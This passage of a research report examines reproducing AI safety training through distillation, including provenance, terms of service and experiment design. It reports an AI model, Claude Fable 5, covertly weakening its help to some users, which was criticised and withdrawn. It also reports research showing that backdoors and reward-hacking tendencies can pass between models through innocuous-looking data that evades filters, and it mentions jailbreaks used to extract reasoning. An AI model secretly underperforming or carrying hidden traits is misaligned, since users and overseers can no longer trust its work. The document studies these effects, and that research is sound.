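A project can test the checkpoint before training to see how much it already refuses, then report only the improvement. However, the improvement may also depend on the earlier training. If fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing refusals, as it seemed to in Gemma and Qwen, a small dataset can have a large effect because the model has little left to learn. This may partly explain why a thousand *STAR-1* examples had such a large effect, although the experiment doesn't show how much the student models had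 already learned about refusing.

Chacón Menke and Tan suppressed the refusal direction first, which lowers the starting score but leaves the rest of the earlier training in place. It also badly damaged the moral judgment of one of their models. Starting from a base checkpoint is better, provided researchers also check what the checkpoint's developer added to the pre-training data.

### Anthropic's accusation against three Chinese labs

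On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000.

DeepSeek's collection was the smallest but may be the most relevant to safety, because it included tasks in which Claude graded answers against a rubric. A model trained to earn high grades from Claude could adopt Claude's standards without imitating its answers. But training on Claude's outputs doesn't necessarily make a model behave like Claude. DeepSeek also had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to politically sensitive questions, which Anthropic thinks helped train DeepSeek's models to avoid censored topics.

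Anthropic based its attributions on IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It says it traced the metadata to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. Anthropic's post doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions.

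None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026) reports that in July, Moonshot executive Huang Zhenxin denied that the company's new Kimi K3 was a distilled copy of existing models and credited its performance to its original architecture. He was responding to rumors about K3, which came out months after Anthropic's February post, so this wasn't a reply to Anthropic's accusation.

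That same week, White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5, according to *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence. OpenAI's Dean Ball, who criticized K3's release, acknowledged that distillation alone couldn't explain the model's performance, according to 李.

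Some support for the February accusation comes from outside Anthropic. Just Security, a law and policy website, reports that OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs. On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA named all three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, in a joint advisory. But OpenAI competes with the accused companies, and the agencies may have relied partly on information from American labs.

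China's Ministry of Commerce called the agencies' claims groundless, Chen and Li reported in the state-run *Global Times* (*China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The ministry also said that developers around the world, including American ones, use distillation. That is true, but it doesn't establish whether these companies collected Claude's outputs.

Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) widened the accusation to seven labs and attributed over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. It also alleged that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning traces to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. According to the report, SenseTime bought transcripts from outside vendors, so counting a lab's own requests to Claude can miss some of its training data.

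EconoTimes notes that Anthropic's counts cover different periods for different labs and don't establish how much distillation contributed to China's AI sector. *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023* (Stan, 2026) provides an indirect comparison. ByteDance reportedly forbade distillation, is the one major Chinese lab that Anthropic hasn't accused, and has fallen behind several smaller rivals that Anthropic did accuse. This is consistent with distillation giving those rivals an advantage, but the companies differ in many other ways.

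### Projects that used these companies' models

Several of the best-known reproductions relied on models from the accused companies. The specific allegations don't match those models closely.

| Open-weight model | Role | What the allegations cover |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Wrote answers for *STAR-1*, SafeChain and Olmo 3 Think | Collection by DeepSeek, with no student model named |
| Qwen3 32B | Wrote preferred answers and scored attempts for Olmo 3 Think | Training of the later Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 |
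| GLM 4.5 Air | Wrote preferred answers for *Open Character Training* | Collection in June and July 2026, after the project's 2025 paper |

Anthropic's February post doesn't date DeepSeek's campaign, but the US advisory alleges that Chinese firms have targeted American models since at least late 2024. The timing therefore doesn't rule out an influence on R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, or on GLM 4.5 Air and Qwen3, which came out later that year. None of this shows that any of the three models was trained on Claude's outputs.

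These projects keep their classification and can still say that an open-weight model wrote their answers, but they can't claim that their student models are free of closed-model behavior. A provenance record should list such a teacher's training data as undisclosed and mention the accusation against its developer.

It also matters which closed model the teacher may have learned from. *STAR-1* follows an OpenAI method, so OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek is more relevant to it than Anthropic's. If R1 had learned from OpenAI's answers, some of *STAR-1*'s success could come from indirectly copying the models of the lab whose method it tests. For *Open Character Training*, the equivalent risk is that GLM had learned from Claude.

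A project that uses a company's API also risks getting answers from a different model than the one it chose. In its September report, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with selected requests from coding tools such as Claude Code. A project that bought answers from such a service could be distilling Claude without knowing it. Running downloaded weights avoids this problem and lets the project record exactly which model wrote the data.

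### Subliminal learning

Developers who suspect that their teacher model has picked up Claude's behavior might delete answers that mention Claude or sound like it. This filtering can fail because of subliminal learning, in which a teacher's traits pass to a student model through data with no visible connection to those traits. Cloud and colleagues first showed this effect in 2025.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a typical version of the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They gave the teacher a system prompt saying that it loves cats, then had it continue lists of numbers such as "378, 232, 489, 550". They discarded any reply that contained anything except three-digit numbers and trained the student on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the teacher's system prompt. Afterward, the student was more likely to mention cats when asked about its favorite animal.

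Cloud and colleagues explained the effect with a mathematical argument that assumes a shared starting model. In a simplified version, the teacher's weights move from that starting point by a small amount Δ as it acquires the trait. For any given prompt, this changes the teacher's outputs by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The student then takes one small training step from the same starting point toward the teacher's outputs. If the loss is half the squared error, the step is ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the learning rate. Its overlap with the teacher's own change is

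Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

which is never negative. The step therefore can't move the student away from the teacher's change, and usually moves it closer, whatever the prompt is about. If the student has different starting weights, it has a different J, and its outputs already differ from the teacher's for unrelated reasons, so the guarantee disappears. The argument also covers only a single small step, whereas real training takes many.

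Cloud and colleagues' attempts to transfer traits between different models mostly failed. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer, but it was usually much weaker. The researchers gave small base models from the Pythia and OLMo families a favorite animal, then trained students on numbers those models wrote. Control students learned from the numbers of unbiased models. The table shows how often a student gave the animal a higher probability than every control did, and the typical size of the effect in those runs.

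| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

A few runs with different models had large effects, including one gain of 61.1 points. But in Pythia, the strongest of these results often came after long training that also made the students worse at modeling language.

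To test what transmits the trait, the researchers also recorded how often each number came first in a biased teacher's lists, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These lists preserved 40 to 92 percent of the effect in Pythia and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. A filter that checks one example at a time can't detect this kind of signal, because no single list contains anything unusual.

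Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It depended on the size of the LoRA adapter, disappeared when they trained all the weights, and mostly vanished when the system prompt changed. One Qwen student mentioned wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers with the system prompt from training, and in 12.9 percent with no system prompt. But Tang and colleagues got transfer when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model, so LoRA isn't essential.

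Traits more complex than a favorite animal can also transfer. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports transferring better letter counting, a backdoor and a tendency to hack in an agent task, though success depended on the exact setup.

Direct hidden transfer from Claude or GPT to an open-weight student should still be weak, because their starting weights normally differ. However, *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. Two open models in the same family may also share starting weights, so if one Qwen model learned a trait from Claude's text, it might pass that trait to another Qwen model through seemingly unrelated data. This chain is speculative, but *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that once a trait reached the first student in a series of models,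 it faded only slowly in later ones.

Training on an open teacher's token probabilities increases the risk. Tang and colleagues had student models generate ordinary text that didn't mention a particular animal, then trained them to match the probabilities that a teacher biased toward that animal assigned to the text. The preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, including pairs of Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models.

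### Judges that select answers

A closed judge can influence a student even if it writes none of the training text. Suppose an open model's refusals are half blunt and half explained, and the judge keeps 30 percent of the blunt ones and 90 percent of the explained ones. The share of explained refusals in the remaining data is

0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 75 percent

If the student learns this mix exactly and the project repeats the process, the share rises to 90 percent. The preference for explanations came from the judge, even though the open model wrote every word.

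*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* describes Logit-Linear Selection, which keeps existing preference pairs that agree with a teacher that has been given a trait. Tang and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that preferences can pass between model families through filtered text. However, the method looks for examples that carry the trait, so it shows how strong the effect of selection alone can be, rather than the effect of an ordinary safety judge.

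Ordinary judges may have less effect. Lambert and colleagues got almost the same average scores with GPT-4o and an open Llama model as judges. But students with similar averages can still differ in tone or in which borderline requests they refuse, so this result doesn't settle how much the GPT-4o filter shaped *STAR-1*. Detailed rules also leave a judge less room for its own preferences than asking it to pick the "better" answer.

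Open judges other than WildGuard may also have learned from a closed model. Anthropic alleges that Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai and the GLM models, used Claude to judge its models' outputs and to score and filter training data. If so, a project that uses a GLM model as a judge could pick up some of Claude's standards.

### Tests for closed-model influence

The simplest test for closed-model influence is to ask a model who made it, in many different wordings, and count the companies it names. The result can be a false positive, because a model that calls itself ChatGPT may have learned that from the web, where many conversations include the name. The test can also miss real influence, because some developers remove such names from their data, as Ai2 did. A system prompt can hide the influence too. Qwen2.5's default prompt identifies the model as "Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud", so the test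 should include runs without a system prompt. It should also use downloaded weights, since a company's API might forward the question to another model. Asking the starting checkpoint the same questions helps separate what the project added from what was already there.

The wording of refusals is easy to compare, but it is weak evidence of which model a project copied. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified the reasons that 16 models gave for declining requests. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92 percent of its refusals, Llama-3.1-8B in 77 percent and Llama-3.1-70B in 68 percent. A student that refuses without explanation could therefore resemble models from either OpenAI or Meta. Stock phrases also spread through the web and shared datasets, which causes more false positives. The comparison misses copying when a project rewrites the teacher's answers or keeps the teacher's decisions but changes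 the tone. Rare phrases and repeated mistakes are better evidence than common apologies, especially if they are absent from the starting checkpoint.

A classifier can use many small clues at once. The tester trains it to tell apart answers from several known models, then applies it to the student's answers. A classifier that has to choose among five models will pick one even if the student learned from none of them, so it needs a "none of these" option and training examples from unrelated models. Even an accurate classifier can mislead when contamination is rare. Suppose it flags 95 percent of models that learned from Claude and 5 percent of those that didn't. If 100 out of 1,000 models learned from Claude, it flags 95 of them and 45 others, so about a third of the flagged models didn't learn from Claude.

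Classifiers can also miss influence when the type of text changes. The classifier that recognized Maiya and colleagues' personas well in chat did much worse on emails. The training and test answers should therefore cover the same tasks in similar lengths and formats.

If the suspected teacher is open-weight, a tester can also examine the models' activations. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* subtracts the base model's average activations from those of the teachers, then measures how far a student has moved in the resulting direction. This might reveal a trait that rarely appears in the student's answers. But the student can move in that direction for other reasons, and the test can miss traits that activations represent in some other way. The test requires the teacher's weights, so it can't be used with Claude or GPT.

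Replacing the teacher or judge is more work but gives better evidence, because it changes one part of the pipeline and measures the effect. The project trains with the original and the replacement, keeping the prompts, specification, starting checkpoint and training settings the same, and repeats the runs with different random seeds. If the student is just as safe with an open judge, the closed judge wasn't necessary for that result. If safety falls, the closed model's standards may have mattered, but the result may also be a false positive caused by a worse replacement. The test can also give a false negative when both models share a source. For example, replacing GPT-4o with WildGuard doesn't remove GPT-4's influence, because WildGuard was trained on GPT-4's labels. When testing a teacher, it helps to add a run in which it answers without the specification, since this shows what the student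 learns from the teacher's default behavior.

To test the effect of chatbot text on the web, a project can run its method on an older base model such as LLaMA 1 or Pythia. If the method still works, it doesn't need a base model trained on ChatGPT's answers. But closed-model behavior can still enter through a recent teacher or judge model. Failure is harder to interpret because older base models are weaker, so the missing chatbot text may not be the cause. The project should also try several prompt formats before comparing refusal rates, since Pythia went from refusing 13 percent of harmful requests to refusing all of them without any training.

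## What terms of service forbid, and what that does to the evidence

To find out what a closed teacher model contributes, a project has to train at least one student model on the teacher's answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict this in their terms of service, which influences which experiments people run and how much they say about them.

### What the three companies prohibit

OpenAI's agreement with API and business customers bars them from using its models' output to develop AI models "that compete with OpenAI's products and services". OpenAI makes two exceptions. Customers may train models that mainly classify or organize data, provided they don't distribute or sell those models to anyone else. They may also fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its paid service.

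This wording dates from May 2025. OpenAI updated the agreement that December. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms, recorded another edit in May 2026 that changed only the header. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a supplement last updated on November 13, add no exception for research.

Anthropic's commercial terms, which cover its API, are similar. As quoted by ConductAtlas, they forbid using Claude to build a competing product, "including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic approves. Customers also may not reverse engineer or duplicate the service, or help anyone else try to do any of this. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* lift the ban on training for customers who use Anthropic's own fine-tuning service.

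People who use Claude through the website or app accept a different contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid using Claude to develop competing products, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence" model. It is unclear whether the ban covers every model or only those that compete with Claude.

A help article from Anthropic gives examples of permitted and prohibited uses that seem to conflict. Customers may use Claude's outputs to train specialized tools that don't compete with Anthropic's models, such as classifiers that sort content or detect sentiment. But the prohibited uses include "using Outputs as training targets for models", and a classifier trained on Claude's labels uses those labels as training targets. The most likely explanation is that the list of prohibited uses applies only to competing models, since it follows a sentence about them.

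The same list includes "reverse engineering training methods". Because the terms govern the use of Anthropic's services, this phrase could matter more to someone who questions Claude to work out how Anthropic trained it than to a team that rebuilds Constitutional AI from the published paper without using Claude.

Google has broadened its rules. The *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) bar customers from using the API to develop competing models and from trying to extract or replicate the underlying models. A later version extends the second ban to "any component of the Services", including the underlying data. ConductAtlas' summary, *Gemini API Terms of Service*, lists both restrictions. Google's general terms, which cover its consumer products, seem to go further. According to ConductAtlas, they prohibit using Google's AI-generated content to train other machine learning models,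 whether or not those models compete.

The API terms of all three companies depend on the word "compete", but none of them define how similar or successful a model has to be to count as competing. A 3-billion-parameter model that a university trains to study refusals is unlikely to take customers from ChatGPT. But it is still a general chat model, and anyone can use it for free if the university releases it.

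### Authorized and adversarial distillation

Open-weight models come with licenses instead of terms of service, and many of these licenses allow distillation. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT license and explicitly allowed developers to use it to train other models. Alibaba released Qwen3 under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 license. Meta's license for Llama 3, however, barred using the model's outputs to improve other language models. For Llama 3.1, Meta dropped the ban and instead required any released model trained on its outputs to have a name beginning with "Llama".

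The Frontier Model Forum uses permission to separate authorized from adversarial distillation. Distillation is authorized if it happens within one company or if the teacher is an open model with a permissive license. Adversarial distillation "often involves covert or indirect access" by malicious actors and often breaks the developer's terms.

Many academic projects fit neither description. Suppose a university team pays for API access under its own name, collects 5,000 refusals, trains a student model on them and publishes everything. The team has no permission, but it works openly and aims to make a model safer. The Forum says it doesn't want to discourage legitimate uses, and it acknowledges that each method it lists can have benign purposes, which makes detection difficult. It doesn't say how a lab should treat an open research project that breaks the terms.

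### Four common cases

The table applies the terms to four situations that come up in reproductions. Its answers are a reading of the published wording, and written permission from the lab could change any of them.

| Situation | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| A project trains a chat model on the lab's refusals and releases it | Prohibited if the model competes | Prohibited | Prohibited if the model competes |
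| A project trains a safety classifier on the lab's labels and releases it | Prohibited if the classifier competes | Probably allowed | Prohibited if the classifier competes |
| The lab's model only filters or scores training data for a chat model | Probably prohibited if the chat model competes | Probably prohibited if the chat model competes | Probably prohibited if the chat model competes |
| Someone else downloads the lab's answers and trains on them | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Unclear |

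Anthropic is clearest about chat models, because its help article names general-purpose chatbots and models for open-ended text generation. Under OpenAI's and Google's terms, the project would have to argue that its model doesn't compete. Keeping the model private may not be enough, since both companies restrict developing a competing model as well as releasing one, though it would be harder to show that an unreleased model competes with anything.

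The labs differ most on safety classifiers. OpenAI's exception ends when a project distributes its classifier. Ai2 trained its open classifier, WildGuard, on GPT labels, and a team that did the same today couldn't rely on the exception. It would have to argue that its classifier doesn't compete with OpenAI's products, which include a moderation service. Anthropic allows "content categorization systems" and doesn't say that customers must keep them private.

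These rules also affect contamination tests that train a classifier on closed models' answers. OpenAI's exception appears to allow these tests if the testers keep the classifier private. They could publish the results but not the classifier, so other researchers would have to build their own classifier to check the results.

OpenAI restricts using output to "develop" a model, and a judge's score is output. A project that uses a closed judge's scores to choose training examples or as rewards is using them to develop the student, even though the judge, unlike a teacher, adds no text to the training data. *STAR-1* did this when it used GPT-4o to filter DeepSeek-R1's answers. The Forum's list of distillation methods includes asking a model to grade answers and explain its criteria, which suggests that the labs take this use seriously.

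Grading a finished student model is less likely to break the terms, since the grades only describe it. The risk is greater if the team uses the grades to decide what to fix and then retrains the model.

The last case depends on who accepted OpenAI's terms. Someone who downloads a public dataset of ChatGPT answers may never have agreed to them, and even a downloader with an OpenAI account may be outside the restriction. Under the terms, a customer's output is what the service produces from that customer's own input, and responses generated for other users don't count. On a literal reading, the restriction therefore doesn't cover answers that someone else collected.

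Anthropic's commercial terms restrict accessing its services to build a competitor, but someone who only downloads a dataset of Claude's answers doesn't access those services. The person who published the dataset is at greater risk of breaking the terms, because Anthropic also forbids customers from supporting a third party's attempt to build a competitor. Google's general terms are the least clear. ConductAtlas reports that they apply to everyone who uses Google's services, signed in or not, so most downloaders have probably accepted them. But it's uncertain whether the terms cover Gemini answers obtained from another website.

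A downloader can also face claims that don't depend on the contract. The dataset has its own license, and a lab might sue someone who paid a customer to break the terms. Anthropic has alleged that SenseTime bought Claude transcripts from vendors, the kind of arrangement that could lead to such a lawsuit.

### Could a lab enforce its terms?

To stop distillation through copyright, a lab would first have to own the copyright in its model's answers. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, explains why it probably doesn't. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a US appeals court held that copyright requires a human author, and the Supreme Court has since declined to hear the case. Most copyright offices have reached the same conclusion about machine-generated text or images. Copyright also doesn't protect ideas or methods, so a lab can't use it to claim a model's general approach to refusing.

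The projects described here save the closed model's answers word for word and train on them, so Karim's claim that distillation "copies behaviour, not text" isn't quite right for them. Karim's argument still works without that claim, because copying text infringes copyright only if someone holds a copyright in it. Copyright may protect some parts of a dataset, such as prompts that people wrote or answers they substantially edited.

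OpenAI has given up most of this argument anyway, since its agreement assigns the customer any rights it has in the output. Anthropic's consumer terms also assign any rights Anthropic has, but only to users who comply. A user who broke the terms might not own Claude's answers, but the condition makes little difference if nobody can own those answers.

The labs' stronger claim is for breach of contract, which doesn't require copyright. A customer who promised not to train a competing model can break that promise by training one, even if the training text is free for anyone else to use. But unlike a copyright, a contract binds only the people who accepted it.

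US courts have disagreed about whether a contract can restrict copying when the party enforcing it has no copyright in the material. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a man bought a telephone directory on CD-ROM and put the listings online, although the license limited him to noncommercial use. The appeals court enforced the license even though it assumed that copyright did not protect the listings. Genius, a lyrics website whose terms barred commercial copying, claimed that Google had broken those terms by displaying the site's transcriptions. In 2022, another appeals court held that federal copyright law overrode the claim because Genius was trying to use state contract law to enforce the equivalent of a copyright.

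A lab could argue that its terms are more like those in the *ProCD* case because they restrict competition from its own customers rather than copying in general. That argument might help the lab under copyright law, but courts are sometimes wary of contracts that restrict competition. ConductAtlas notes that such clauses may conflict with antitrust law.

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), Peter Henderson of Princeton and Mark Lemley of Stanford consider the restrictions legally doubtful, especially those against competing models. When they wrote, AI developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sued for damages or an injunction. Henderson and Lemley argue that the terms discourage good-faith research and that legislators, rather than companies, should decide which uses of AI to prohibit. They accept that this would leave developers with fewer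 ways to prevent harmful uses.

Even a weak claim can be a serious risk for a small research group. OpenAI's agreement allows it to seek lost profits from a customer who breaks the restrictions. The agreement caps total liability at what the customer paid over the previous twelve months, which might be a few hundred dollars for a small distillation project. But the cap doesn't apply to willful misconduct, and a team that read the restrictions and went ahead could have trouble showing that its breach was accidental.

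Most disputes with OpenAI go to private arbitration, although the company can ask a court to stop unauthorized use. Arbitrators' decisions usually don't become public precedents, so the terms could stay in use for years without a clear ruling on whether they are valid. OpenAI can also suspend a customer's access for breaking the terms, which may be a more realistic threat than a lawsuit for a lab that depends on the API for other work.

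### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, researchers objected to restrictions on competing developers that Anthropic had built into Claude Fable 5. Anthropic released the model on June 9 with a long document describing its safety tests and safeguards. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a newsletter post by Nathan Lambert, who had worked on Tülu 3, quotes the passage they objected to. When Fable detected requests related to developing frontier language models, Anthropic would make the model's help less effective without telling the user. It could do this by changing the prompt, altering the model's internal activations or adding a small set of trained weights.

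Anthropic's other new safeguards were visible. If Fable detected a request about cybersecurity or biology, or an attempt at distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead, and Anthropic would tell the user. According to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), Anthropic expected the hidden restrictions to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

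People who often disagree with each other were quick to object. Lambert called a model that secretly becomes less capable "categorically misaligned" and said he could no longer trust it for his work on open models. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports fears that academics couldn't benchmark the model or do AI research in the public interest.

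Anthropic reversed course the next day. A spokesperson told Goldman that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) confirms that by June 11 the company had replaced the hidden restrictions with a visible switch to an Opus model. The revised document keeps the original justification, which is that Anthropic worries about speeding up developers whose models could be as dangerous as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards", though it is unsure how severe that risk is. Anthropic adds that its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but that classifiers also stop people who would ignore the terms.

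Critics suspected that Anthropic was calling a commercial restriction a safety measure. One heading in the document gives them some support, since it calls the first version "competitive use safeguards". But a company can have both motives. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help others build frontier models for either reason, and that its serious mistake was hiding what it had done.

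In its help article, Anthropic makes the commercial argument that customers who train competitors on Claude's answers benefit from its heavy spending on making Claude safe and useful while paying only for the API. This is a reasonable objection to a company that copies Claude's coding ability, but a weaker one to a university that copies a few thousand refusals, because the university gains little that it could sell.

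The safety argument is also weaker when a project distills refusals, since the project is trying to add safeguards. Anthropic still could not monitor how people use the resulting model.

*Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, rejects the restrictions more broadly. It compares them to Microsoft forbidding customers to write competing software with its tools, or Google barring searches for information on building a search engine. The comparison works well for someone who asks Claude to debug training code, but less well for distillation. A model's answers can transfer some of its abilities to a competitor, whereas a collection of Word documents isn't enough to build a copy of Microsoft Word.

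The article also says that Fable still refuses to use its latest capabilities to help AI researchers, which is broader than what Anthropic describes. Anthropic says the classifiers target frontier work such as pre-training pipelines, large-scale training infrastructure and chip design, and shouldn't affect most AI research. Fine-tuning a small model to refuse harmful requests isn't on that list. But Anthropic also says it put coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner and warned that users might see more false positives, so some ordinary research requests may trigger the classifiers.

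The visible safeguards also complicate the study of Fable's refusals. A set of prompts for safety training normally includes questions about hacking and biological weapons, the subjects most likely to trigger the classifiers. In the app, Opus 4.8 would answer those questions instead. Through the API, Anthropic blocks the request by default and returns a category for the refusal, although developers can choose to have another model answer. A project that saved all of this as "Fable's answers" would mix the trained behavior of two models with blocks by a filter. Anthropic labels these cases, so a careful team can separate them. Under the original policy on frontier development, users would have had no such label.

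The policy debate soon widened to include open-weight models. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the White House could sanction Chinese laboratories that release them, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). The year before, the Commerce Department had considered restrictions that would have effectively required American companies to get a license to use some Chinese models. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei responded that the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wanted the government to prevent large-scale distillation, control exports of advanced chips, and require safety tests for powerful models, open or closed.

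Lambert, by contrast, thinks labs deserve more sympathy if competitors are using jailbreaks to extract hidden reasoning. If competitors are only paying for ordinary answers, he has little sympathy for labs that want the government to act, even though the labs' terms prohibit distillation. He also wants Anthropic to publish more evidence about what the Chinese companies did.

Sanctions on Chinese models would affect safety research too. *STAR-1*, Olmo 3 Think and *Open Character Training* all relied on Chinese models to write target responses. If American researchers lost access to such models while the closed labs kept their current terms, the researchers would have fewer strong teacher models they were permitted to use.

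### How the terms distort what researchers report

Restrictions on training can bias the evidence even if no court would enforce them, because a team that may have broken the terms has a reason not to name its teacher model. Suppose 100 projects train safe models, 40 with closed teachers and 60 with open ones. All 60 projects with open teachers name them, but only 20 of the 40 with closed teachers do. Of the 80 projects that name a teacher, 25 percent used a closed one, although the true share among all 100 is 40 percent.

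Real teams leave out sources for many reasons, including carelessness, so a missing source is weaker evidence than in this example. But a reader shouldn't assume that projects with missing sources resemble those that name them. The risk of misleading readers is greatest when a team says it followed a lab's published method but doesn't say where its answers came from. If they came from a closed model, the paper will seem to have disclosed more than it did.

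The terms also give teams a reason to keep their datasets private. Publishing a closed model's answers shows what a project collected, and under Anthropic's terms it might count as helping someone else train a competitor. Without the data, other researchers can't check what a student model was trained on. Zhang and colleagues' student models did better when trained on o1-mini's simple refusals than on its full set of answers. A reader who had only the full-set result, and not the answers, might have concluded that refusals don't transfer.

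A team may withhold data for safety rather than to hide something. Datasets of harmful requests can be dangerous, which was Ai2's concern with WildGuardMix. A project can reduce the uncertainty by stating why it withheld the data and publishing how many answers came from each model.

Licenses also influence the choice of teacher. DeepSeek and Qwen models are attractive for their permissive terms, but also because researchers can see their reasoning traces and run them on their own computers, so it is hard to tell how much the license matters. Much of the recent evidence about reasoning teachers comes from a few open-weight families, and it may not apply to Claude or GPT models, which have different safety training.

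The greatest loss may be the experiments that nobody runs. Outside researchers would need Anthropic's permission to compare a rebuild of Constitutional AI with a student model trained on Claude's answers, or to test the company's statement about lost safeguards. Anthropic could run both experiments itself, but it would also decide whether to publish the results.

OpenAI has the same kind of advantage. Its experiment comparing reasoning traces with summaries as training material used data that outsiders don't have. The result is useful, but it supports the company's decision to hide the traces, and nobody else can repeat the experiment on the same models.

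The terms don't stop everyone. Lambert and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues openly named the OpenAI models they used as teachers, while Gudibande and colleagues mostly avoided the API. Claude has been used less often to teach refusals, perhaps because Anthropic's rules are more explicit or because OpenAI's models became popular earlier. Some recent projects have trained on documents Claude wrote. This doesn't necessarily breach the terms, since Anthropic can give permission and a research model might not compete with Claude.

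A project that uses a closed model can clarify its position by recording the account type, the collection dates and the version of the terms in its provenance record. If it has written permission, it should report any conditions, especially whether the lab could review the results before publication. Permission removes the legal doubt but can bias the evidence if labs mainly approve experiments they expect to turn out well.

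A research exception would help more. OpenAI already lets customers train classifiers that they don't distribute, and it could extend this to student models that researchers keep private or delete after testing. Other groups could repeat the experiment under the same exception. OpenAI would have to trust researchers not to release the models, but it already trusts customers this way with classifiers, and it could limit the exception to a few thousand answers on safety topics.

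## Designing a reproduction and reading its result

Getting a safer model by rebuilding Constitutional AI doesn't by itself establish that Anthropic's paper gave outsiders enough information to reproduce the method. The starting checkpoint may already have been able to refuse harmful requests, or a closed model may have supplied the safe answers. A team can rule out many such explanations, but it has to plan the comparisons before it starts training.

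### What a success shows

Successfully rebuilding a method shows that the paper was enough for a team with those skills and tools. Hugging Face's 2024 rebuild, for example, used Mistral-7B and direct preference optimization, neither of which existed when Anthropic published its method in 2022. The rebuild therefore can't show that outsiders could have reproduced the method then.

Successful behavior distillation shows that the model's outputs were enough to copy its behavior. It provides almost no evidence about the paper, because the team could have done this without reading it.

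Neither result shows that the lab trained its own model that way. Several procedures can lead to the same refusals, and a rebuild may work because the team found its own replacement for a step the lab did not disclose. To learn what the lab did, outsiders need evidence from the lab, such as Anthropic's confirmation in 2025 that it had trained Claude on a document about the model's character.

Patent law has a useful standard for how much detail is enough. In the United States, a patent has to describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to make and use it. That person may have to experiment, as long as the experimentation isn't "undue", according to USPTO's *The Enablement Requirement* (2013), a section of the US patent office's manual that the office has since revised. Examiners weigh eight factors, including how predictable the field is, how much direction the inventor gives and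 how much experimentation is still needed. The patent can leave out what people in the field already know. By this standard, a safety paper doesn't have to explain supervised fine-tuning, but it would count against the paper if a reader failed 200 times before succeeding.

The breadth of the claim matters too. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), Amgen claimed every antibody that acted on a particular protein in a certain way, but its patent identified only 26 of them by their structure. The Supreme Court rejected the claims because "the more one claims, the more one must enable." Similarly, if a rebuild makes an 8-billion-parameter chat model refuse more harmful requests, the paper gave enough detail to produce that result, but it may not give enough to reproduce the judgment of the lab's best model.

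### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule shows how much a result should change someone's mind. Let p be the probability, before the project, that the paper discloses enough. Let a be the probability that the project succeeds if the paper does disclose enough, and b the probability that it succeeds if the paper doesn't. After a success, the probability that the paper discloses enough is

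ap / [ap + b(1 − p)]

After a failure, 1 − a replaces a and 1 − b replaces b in the formula. The table starts with p at 50 percent, and all its success rates are invented.

| Project | Succeeds if the paper is enough | Succeeds if it isn't | Paper is enough, after a success | Paper is enough, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
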